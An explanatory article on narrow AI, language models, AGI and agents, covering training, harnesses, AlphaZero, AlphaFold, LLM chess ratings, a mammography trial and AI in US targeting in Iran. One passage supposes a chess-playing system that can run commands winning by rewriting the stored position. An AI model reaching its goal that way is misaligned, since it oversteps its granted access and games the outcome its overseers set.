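# Narrow AI, large language models and AGI: capability, agency and where current systems stand

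## What narrow AI, large language models, AGI and agents are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people need intelligence for, such as playing chess, finding a tumour on a scan, translating a letter or proving a theorem. The machines themselves are also called AI. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large mathematical function adjusted through training to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability, though several definitions compete. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and receiving the results before it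 continues.

Everyday usage blurs these terms. *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), a radio programme announcement from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, contrasts AGI with plain AI, which it calls "task-specific". Its examples of plain AI are finding a recipe, summarising a contract and explaining how a car works. One ordinary chatbot does all three, so "task-specific" is the wrong word for it, yet few people would call every chatbot an AGI.

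### AI, machine learning and language models

The field of artificial intelligence took its name at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, some participants lobbied for "complex information processing" instead. In much of the early work, programmers wrote down facts and rules as symbols, and the program reasoned from them. According to *Defining AI Agents*, a survey by Lassiter and Bent (2026), the main weakness of this approach is that it is hard to translate the real world into symbols accurately, and harder still to do it quickly enough for the program to act on the result.

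Machine learning is the branch of AI in which the computer finds rules in data. The programmer supplies examples and a procedure for adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's outputs fit the examples. A neural network is one such program, made of layers of simple arithmetic in which each parameter sets how strongly one number affects the next.

Training can adjust a system in several ways. In supervised learning, people label the examples ("tumour", "no tumour") and the system learns to map inputs to labels. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) note in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* that such a system cannot go beyond the labels it started with. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Language models begin with self-supervised learning, in which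 the answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label anything.

Language models are one part of machine learning, which is itself one part of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was AI but used little machine learning. A spam filter trained on labelled mail uses machine learning but cannot generate text.

### How developers make a language model, and how it runs

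Developers start by collecting a huge body of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and cutting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the candidate for the next place. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

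Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the bar means "given". The goal of training is to make the real texts in the collection as probable as possible. At each position the network receives a penalty, called the loss, of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. An algorithm then works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, and makes that change. Training a large model repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

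Predicting the next token demands more than it seems to, because the token depends on chemistry in a chemistry textbook and on chess in the record of a chess game. A network that keeps lowering its error across all this material has to learn some of the regularities behind it. Language models can do a wide range of tasks because this training sets no task beyond prediction, and the text contains traces of most of the tasks that people write about.

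This stage produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. If a user types "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because in a list of quiz questions, one question follows another.

Running the model means sampling from it. After the words "The capital of France is", the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Software draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again for the next one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. When T is one half, two candidates at 0.8 and 0.2 become roughly 0.94 and 0.06. Because of this randomness, the same question can get a right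 answer one time and a wrong answer the next, so a single transcript, however impressive or embarrassing, is weak evidence about a model.

A model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so it retains a conversation only as text in its input. The maximum length of that input is called the context window.

Instruction training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same loss function as before. Then they often add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second network learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer, and the developers use that score as the reward.

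A further round of reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The model produces many attempts at a problem, each with long written working before the answer. A program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the token choices in the successful attempts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, trace the idea to work in 2022 by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, who trained language models on the models' own successful chains of reasoning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include OpenAI's o1, from 2024, among the models whose advances rely on written reasoning.

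Reinforcement learning still leaves a model producing one token at a time, but it trains the model to earn a reward rather than to predict what a human writer would probably have put next. The rewarded output can include steps that no writer in the training text ever took. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of the first stage of training and of the form of the output, but it leaves out the reinforcement learning that also shaped current models. Whether a text predictor can be an agent in any deeper sense is a separate dispute.

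### From a model to an agent

A model on its own turns text into more text. To do anything else it needs a harness, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test. The harness puts the request into the context window with general instructions and a list of available tools, such as "read a file" or "run the tests". The model outputs a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its settings. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. If the result is an error message from the tests, the model might then output a call to open the faulty file, another to change a line and a third to run the tests again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost. For long jobs, the harness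 may also store notes outside the context window and add them back later.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, gives the example of investing, where a language model can describe strategies while an agent can place the trades.

Harnesses can change results a great deal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Each score reflects the model and its harness together, so quoting either one as the ability of the model alone is misleading.

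In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, since developers often do not disclose the parts and outsiders may be unable to separate them. They admit that this has an odd result, much like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This seems tolerable as long as each score comes with a description of the harness.

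There is no agreed definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Suppose a travel service uses a language model only to fill in forms, and a programmer fixed every step in advance. The service plausibly meets OpenAI's definition because it books the trip without help, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's because the model does not choose the steps. Older definitions are even broader. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven, including one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook that covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, even a thermostat.

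Current products are agents in the sense that the model runs in a loop, choosing each action based on the result of the last. This describes how the system operates. Many philosophers require more for agency, such as acting on one's own beliefs and desires, and running in a loop does not show whether a program meets that requirement.

### Where the term "AGI" came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stabilise. He used the phrase for AI that could take over people's work in such a race. It would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and be usable in almost any phase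 of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. The test is whether the system can do a person's job, so it need not be "conscious" or have any other ability that the job does not require.

The paper had little influence on usage, and others coined the phrase again a few years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. He thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007. The book's definition was more demanding than Gubrud's,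 since an AGI also had to have a reasonable degree of "self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was created.

The phrase caught on partly as a complaint. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who felt, after Deep Blue, that their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a "pejorative" that separated researchers with a serious aim from those without one. She points out that the supposedly frivolous work on games later helped the whole field.

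In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik objects to the word "general". She denies that general intelligence exists in machines or in people, because abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Goertzel agrees in part, writing that no real system will ever be totally general but that some are more general than others. The term AGI requires only this difference of degree. Nothing that exists, humans included, can do everything, but AGI can still refer to the goal of a system that can do about the range of things people can do. The limits of that range depend on the definition and the test.

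### Weak and strong AI are a different distinction

Some writers use "weak AI" for narrow systems and "strong AI" for AGI. The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms with different meanings in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), an essay on whether computers understand anything. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands.

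Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. The rules are so good that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Since a computer also just manipulates symbols by rule, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The first objection he addressed was that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics did not accept this answer, and the argument continues.

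The definitions allow a narrow system to have a mind and a general one to lack it. Searle's own target was a very narrow program, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. According to strong AI, even this program understood the stories. Gubrud's AGI, by contrast, could run a factory without being conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle had no quarrel with weak AI, the more modest claim that computers can usefully simulate mental abilities.

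Goertzel avoids "strong AI" as a name for broad, human-level systems partly because it clashes with Searle's use of the term. He also considers it impolite, because it implies that narrow systems are weak, and Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player.

### Four properties that vary separately

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the 2023 paper's definitions of both terms. Performance is the "depth" of a system's capabilities compared with people on a given task, and generality is the "breadth" of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level. Deep Blue, for example, performs strongly at chess but lacks generality because it can't do anything else.

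A pocket calculator has great depth but almost no breadth. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) gives 317 times 913 as an example of a calculation that most people cannot do. A calculator instantly returns 289,421, but it can do only arithmetic. It may not count as AI, and the grading table, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts it, lists calculator software under "No AI". But any machine has some depth and breadth, whether or not it is called AI.

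The ChatGPT of 2023, by contrast, was general but weak. It could draft a letter, explain photosynthesis, write a short program and translate a menu, but it often got the product of two long numbers wrong. It ranked as "Emerging AGI" in the DeepMind scheme. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, which evaluates AI models, explains this rank as ability across a broad range of subjects, below the median skilled person in most of them. Systems of late 2026 are far stronger.

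The two properties are separate concepts but harder to measure separately. If generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level, it depends on which level is chosen. The ChatGPT of 2023 looks broad when compared with an unskilled adult, but most of that breadth disappears when the standard is a professional. Scientific American adds that the 2023 scheme did not specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must manage before it stops being narrow. Unless the level and the tasks are stated, calling a system "general" is close to giving an impression.

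Autonomy is how far a system proceeds without a person directing or approving its steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it on six levels, adapted from the standard for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, the system acts only as its user dictates. In the middle, it does most of the work but needs a person for critical decisions. At the highest level, it does everything without oversight, which they consider undesirable unless strict conditions hold. The people who deploy a system largely choose its autonomy. *How are AI agents used?* treats autonomy as depending on how an agent is configured, regardless of its tools. The same coding agent, with the same model and skill, can stop for approval before every command or work through a long job from a single request.

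Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its steering towards some outcome. It differs from autonomy, though people easily confuse the two. A spam filter can run unsupervised for years, but it sorts each message by its features without steering towards any outcome. If spammers change their wording and junk gets through, the filter does not look for another way to keep the inbox clean. A coding agent that needs permission for every command has less autonomy than the filter, but when one repair fails it tries another, and the aim of passing the tests explains its choices better than any single instruction does. This persistence when the usual route is blocked is a rough sign of a goal. Formal measures exist, but they are harder to apply than the rough sign suggests.

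Goals also differ in complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast switching off a light with setting the right interest rate for a national economy, a task that requires breaking the goal into parts, ordering them and changing the plan as conditions change. They also rate systems on efficacy, which is how much a system can affect its surroundings. A system that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them. Efficacy depends heavily on the tools and access that people grant, so the same model can have very little in one company and a great deal in another.

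One can therefore ask four questions about any AI system. How wide a range of tasks can it do, and to what standard? How well does it perform, compared with which people and using which harness? How much does it do without direction? Does it pursue goals, or is there a simpler explanation for what it does?

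## AlphaZero and AlphaFold, two narrow systems

DeepMind, now called Google DeepMind, built both AlphaZero, which plays board games, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Each does only one kind of task, and does it better than any person can. But AlphaZero chooses its moves to win, while AlphaFold computes an answer and stops. Comparing them shows that a narrow system can pursue a goal, though people often take "narrow" to mean "passive".

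### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Deep Blue and its successors scored chess positions with rules that strong players and programmers had written and tuned by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, replaced those rules with a neural network that began with random play and had no knowledge of chess beyond the rules of the game. The network takes in a position s and produces two outputs:

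(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win.

A first impression like this is often wrong, so AlphaZero checks it with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The program runs many simulated lines of play from the current position. Each simulation follows moves until it reaches a position that the search has not evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move on the way there. At each branching point, the simulation takes the move with the highest total of

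Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have already tried it, N is the number that have passed through the position, and k is a constant.

Suppose k is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. One move has an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.5 and 79 visits, so its total is about 0.16. A second move has an average value of only 0.05 and a probability of 0.1, but because it has just 4 visits, its total is 0.25. The next simulation therefore tries the second move. If it turns out badly, its average drops and the search returns to the first move. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits after the search.

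AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. At the end of each game the rules supply the result, z, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The sum runs over all moves and applies the same kind of logarithmic penalty that trains language models, except that the target is π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. The term with c keeps the parameters small. The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own, so training the network to imitate the search improves its proposals, and the next search starts from those. Training the forecast on the results of finished games steers the search towards moves that win.

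### The 2018 matches

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Training for chess took about nine hours. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer chess championship, after four hours. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, the trained system won 155, lost 6 and drew 839.

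Elo ratings measure chess players' strength. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half, of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. AlphaZero's 57% corresponds to a lead of only about 50 points because very strong players mostly draw, which compresses the scale. Its ratio of almost 26 wins to every loss is a better indication of its advantage.

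The match may not have been fair, because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware that can't be compared directly. But AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It also beat the newest development version of Stockfish, from January 2018, and a version with a strong library of openings. None of these opponents was human, but chess engines had surpassed the best human players years before, which seems enough to call AlphaZero superhuman. Stockfish has since adopted neural networks for judging positions.

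The same algorithm and network design also produced winning programs for shogi, or Japanese chess, and for Go. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 champion program, and in Go it won 61% against its own predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the training method, but the researchers trained a separate system for each game, and the one that learned chess cannot play Go. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), acknowledged that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly.

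### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory is slow and expensive. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

AlphaFold takes in a protein's amino acid sequence together with similar sequences from related proteins, and it can also use known structures. The related sequences help reveal the protein's shape because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, even if they are far apart on the chain. A part of the network called the Evoformer turns these inputs into two arrays of numbers, one for the aligned sequences and one for pairs of amino acids. A structure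 module then converts the arrays into a three-dimensional model. According to *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling*, a review article, the output gives coordinates for every heavy atom, meaning every atom except hydrogen. The network refines its output by feeding it back in three times. It also attaches a confidence score to show biologists which predictions to trust.

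AlphaFold 2 became known through CASP, a protein structure prediction contest held every two years since 1994. The format makes cheating difficult. As *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains, entrants predict structures from sequences while other groups determine them by experiment, and independent assessors then compare the two. In the 2020 round AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to another review, *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The score is the sum, over all the proteins, of how far a group's accuracy exceeded the average entrant's. The gap therefore shows a very large lead, but it does not mean that AlphaFold 2's structures were 2.6 times as accurate as the runner-up's.

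*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) applied AlphaFold to almost all human proteins. Decades of experiments had determined structures for only 17% of the amino acids in them. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its output is still a structure, and biologists have to decide what to do with it.

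### Narrow with a goal, and narrow without one

AlphaZero is strongly goal-directed. If the opponent blocks an attack, the program searches from the new position for another way to win. An observer can predict its play better by working out which move wins than by studying its habits. AlphaFold does not pursue a goal in this way. If a predicted structure is wrong, it does not try another way to reach the right one. Its repeated passes refine a single answer without comparing the consequences of different actions, and its output does not affect the protein.

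The training algorithm steered AlphaFold towards accuracy by changing its parameters, and that steering stopped when training ended. The fall in AlphaFold's errors during training therefore doesn't show that AlphaFold itself steers towards accuracy. AlphaZero, by contrast, still selects moves based on where they lead after its training has ended.

Search is only part of the difference. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, plays at a near-superhuman level without any search. Used this way, Leela is one pass through a network, just as AlphaFold is a few passes through one. But Leela's outputs are moves that change the position the network receives next, and its training favoured moves that lead to wins. The type of program is therefore a poor guide to whether it pursues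 a goal.

Some chess models, unlike AlphaZero, learn to predict the move a human would play, even when it isn't the best one. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) describes one such model, Chessbook-1, built as a sparring partner that plays like a random opponent of a chosen rating and, like people, makes mistakes when short of time. Its prediction is correct when it blunders where a person would probably have blundered. Chessbook-1 is as narrow as AlphaZero and has the same legal moves, but the goal of winning explains its play much less well. That goal still explains some of its play, because the people whose games it learned from were trying to win.

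A narrow system can therefore either pursue a goal or have none. One example of each is enough to show that both are possible, even if most of the narrow systems in use turn out to have no goals.

### Why AlphaZero's goal posed little danger

AlphaZero is superhuman at the games it plays and pursues its goal relentlessly, but nobody had reason to fear it, because its actions, its model of the world and its goal are all confined to the game. Its only actions are legal moves. Its model consists of the position and the rules, which the search uses to work out what follows from each move. Its goal is defined by the result that the rules assign to the final position.

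If someone reached for the power cable during a game, AlphaZero would have no input that could register the hand and no move that could stop it. Its estimate of the result, v, depends only on the position, so it doesn't account for the possibility of being switched off. Faster hardware would not change this, because it would only let AlphaZero search more deeply through chess positions.

Narrowness alone does not give this protection. A missile's guidance system is narrow and steers towards its target, but its actions affect the physical world. AlphaZero was safe because its actions could affect only the game, and a developer could remove that limit without changing the goal. A system that aims to win at chess and can also run commands on the computer that stores the position could win by rewriting the position. The designers of an ordinary chess program do not have to rule this out, because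 the program cannot do it.

### How firm the line is today

Narrow and general systems are still easy to tell apart at the top level of chess, but this has become harder below that level. General language models used to play badly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest model tested, OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting, reached a rating of about 758, far below a human master.

They also struggled to follow the rules. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models of February 2026 play one another. Each model received the position and earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves, and lost the game if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move. The weakest models needed more than five retries per game, and often more than ten. Only about 10 to 20% of these retries came in the first half of a game, probably partly because the models had memorised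 common openings. The best models, from Google's Gemini family, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game. A dedicated engine does not have this problem, because programmers build the rules into it.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests how models do beyond memorised openings. It consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. In December 2025 the best model found fewer than 40% of the moves. The two best of five human players found 75%, each on a sample of about 20 puzzles.

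Models have improved since then. In November 2026, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reported Game Arena chess ratings of 1648 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 1437 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1315 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These ratings can't be compared with human ratings, because the scale sets the weakest of its 39 models to zero. But the 211-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra means that Gemini should score about 77% against GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon used about 16,000 tokens per move, which cost roughly 16 cents.

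Bhaskar and colleagues rated several systems on the scale of the chess website Lichess, after 32 games each, to compare them with engines and people. The figure for Leela's network is from their paper, as reported in Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN, a specialist built around a language model | 2697 |
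| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model | 2071 |

By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about one point in a hundred games against Leela's network. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 333 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro in Game Arena, which would put it around 2,500 on the Lichess scale. That figure is a rough guess because the opponents and settings differed, but it is still well below Leela's rating.

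A general model can also make up for its weakness at chess by using or building a narrow system. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes giving general models Leela as a tool that returned its five best moves with evaluations. A model with that tool can play strong chess by copying the top move. A model can even write its own engine. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), the best chess engine written by AI coding agents reached a rating of about 2096, though one of the weaker ones reached only about 520.

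QUEEN, from Princeton, puts a general language model inside a narrow chess system. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen connected Leela's network, which processes the board, to a small language model that writes out a move and the reasons for it. They first trained the connection on questions about positions, such as which pieces can give check. Then they ran seven rounds of a procedure like AlphaZero's. The model proposes three moves and analyses the position after each, and another language model merges the analyses into one explanation. QUEEN trains on the result if Stockfish rates the line at least as good as before. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. *CHSM8* (2026), by another team, reports a rating of 2354 over 200 games on a scale based on Stockfish, so whether QUEEN counts as "grandmaster level" depends on how its rating is measured.

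Much of this strength comes from Leela. When the Princeton team removed Leela's network at an early stage of training, the rating fell from 1782 to 514. The finished QUEEN picked a different move from Leela in 54% of test positions, so it does not simply copy Leela's choices. However, the team had selected positions with at least five nearly equal moves, where a different choice does little harm. QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its play. It scored 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts in them, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge.

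## Breast screening, military targeting and chatbots under one name

In 2026, software that scores breast X-rays made the news for helping doctors catch more cancers. Software that helps the US military plan air strikes also drew coverage after missiles hit a primary school in Iran. Headlines called both "AI", the word they also use for chatbots. The two systems work quite differently, and the military one combines several technologies.

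### The Swedish breast screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A trial called MASAI tested whether software could take over part of that work, using version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a design for analysing images. It moves small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture. A filter gives a high value wherever the pixels match its pattern, such as an edge or a bright speck. Later layers filter those values in turn to detect larger shapes. Training on mammograms with known diagnoses sets the numbers in the filters. The network gives each new mammogram a risk score and marks suspicious spots, but it cannot hold a conversation or write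 a report.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without the Transpara software. In the other group, Transpara scored each mammogram first. Radiologists then read every mammogram with help from the software's output, with one reading those that had a low or intermediate score and two reading those that had a high score.

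Breast screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. The rest were "interval cancers", which doctors diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result, so false alarms were no more common with the software.

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count the software as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that standard. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that the software is not much worse on this outcome,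 and possibly better. ecancer nevertheless reported that the software "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

The evidence for a higher detection rate is stronger (p = 0.031). The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without. Some of the extra tumours may have been too slow-growing ever to cause harm, and finding those, which is called overdiagnosis, raises the detection rate without helping anyone. The increase appeared in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be harmless. Overdiagnosis is therefore less likely to explain the whole increase, but the trial can't rule it out.

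The software also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to an earlier analysis of the trial cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). For a health service short of radiologists, this may be the most useful result. The trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work, one of which used one version of one program. No group had its mammograms read by software alone, so the results don't show that AI is better than doctors.

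### What Maven is made of

The Maven Smart System, made by the US data company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for choosing and planning strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces the system's history, which helps distinguish its parts.

Project Maven began in 2017 with computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images. Its software sorted through drone footage and flagged possible militant hideouts. Like Transpara, this software looks for patterns in pixels, but it works in much worse conditions. In now-dated Pentagon figures, which Air Force Times cites from a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

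Palantir later added data fusion, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other records into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the system replaced "eight or nine systems". An officer can click on a target and get suggestions for which unit should attack it and with what weapons. Much of this work is matching records about the same place and ranking options. Software can do that without a neural network, and any mistake in the records carries over into its results.

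The language model was added last. Klare dates the addition of Anthropic's Claude to late 2024 and describes a combined system that can list targets by type, rank them by importance and draw up new lists after reading damage reports. It is unclear from this description which of those tasks Claude does. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but that it "did not draw up lists of targets". The Decoder, by contrast, reported that Claude, within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

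Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, was apparently involved as well as Claude. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes a court filing in which the US government said it had also used Grok for strikes on Iran.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, reports that at least two alleged US missiles struck the school and a pharmacy next to it, killing at least 157 people, the great majority of them children. Counts differ, and Iranian state media gave a figure of 182, according to KEYT.

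The United States had not formally accepted blame by early July, but reporters quickly established that it was probably responsible. In March The Washington Post (2026) found that the school had been on a US target list, and its sources confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation indicated the US military was responsible. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and US intelligence records still listed it as military. The Guard is a branch of Iran's armed forces. Albergotti writes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that Iranian business listings included the school.

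Three sources later told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development software. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and had several layers.

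AI's share of the blame is disputed. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, blamed the people who had compiled the target lists over decades. They said the compound was a "deliberate target", one selected well in advance, and that people would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But in September Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and old satellite images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

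Anthropic's position is less clear. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). His statement does not rule out Claude's involvement.

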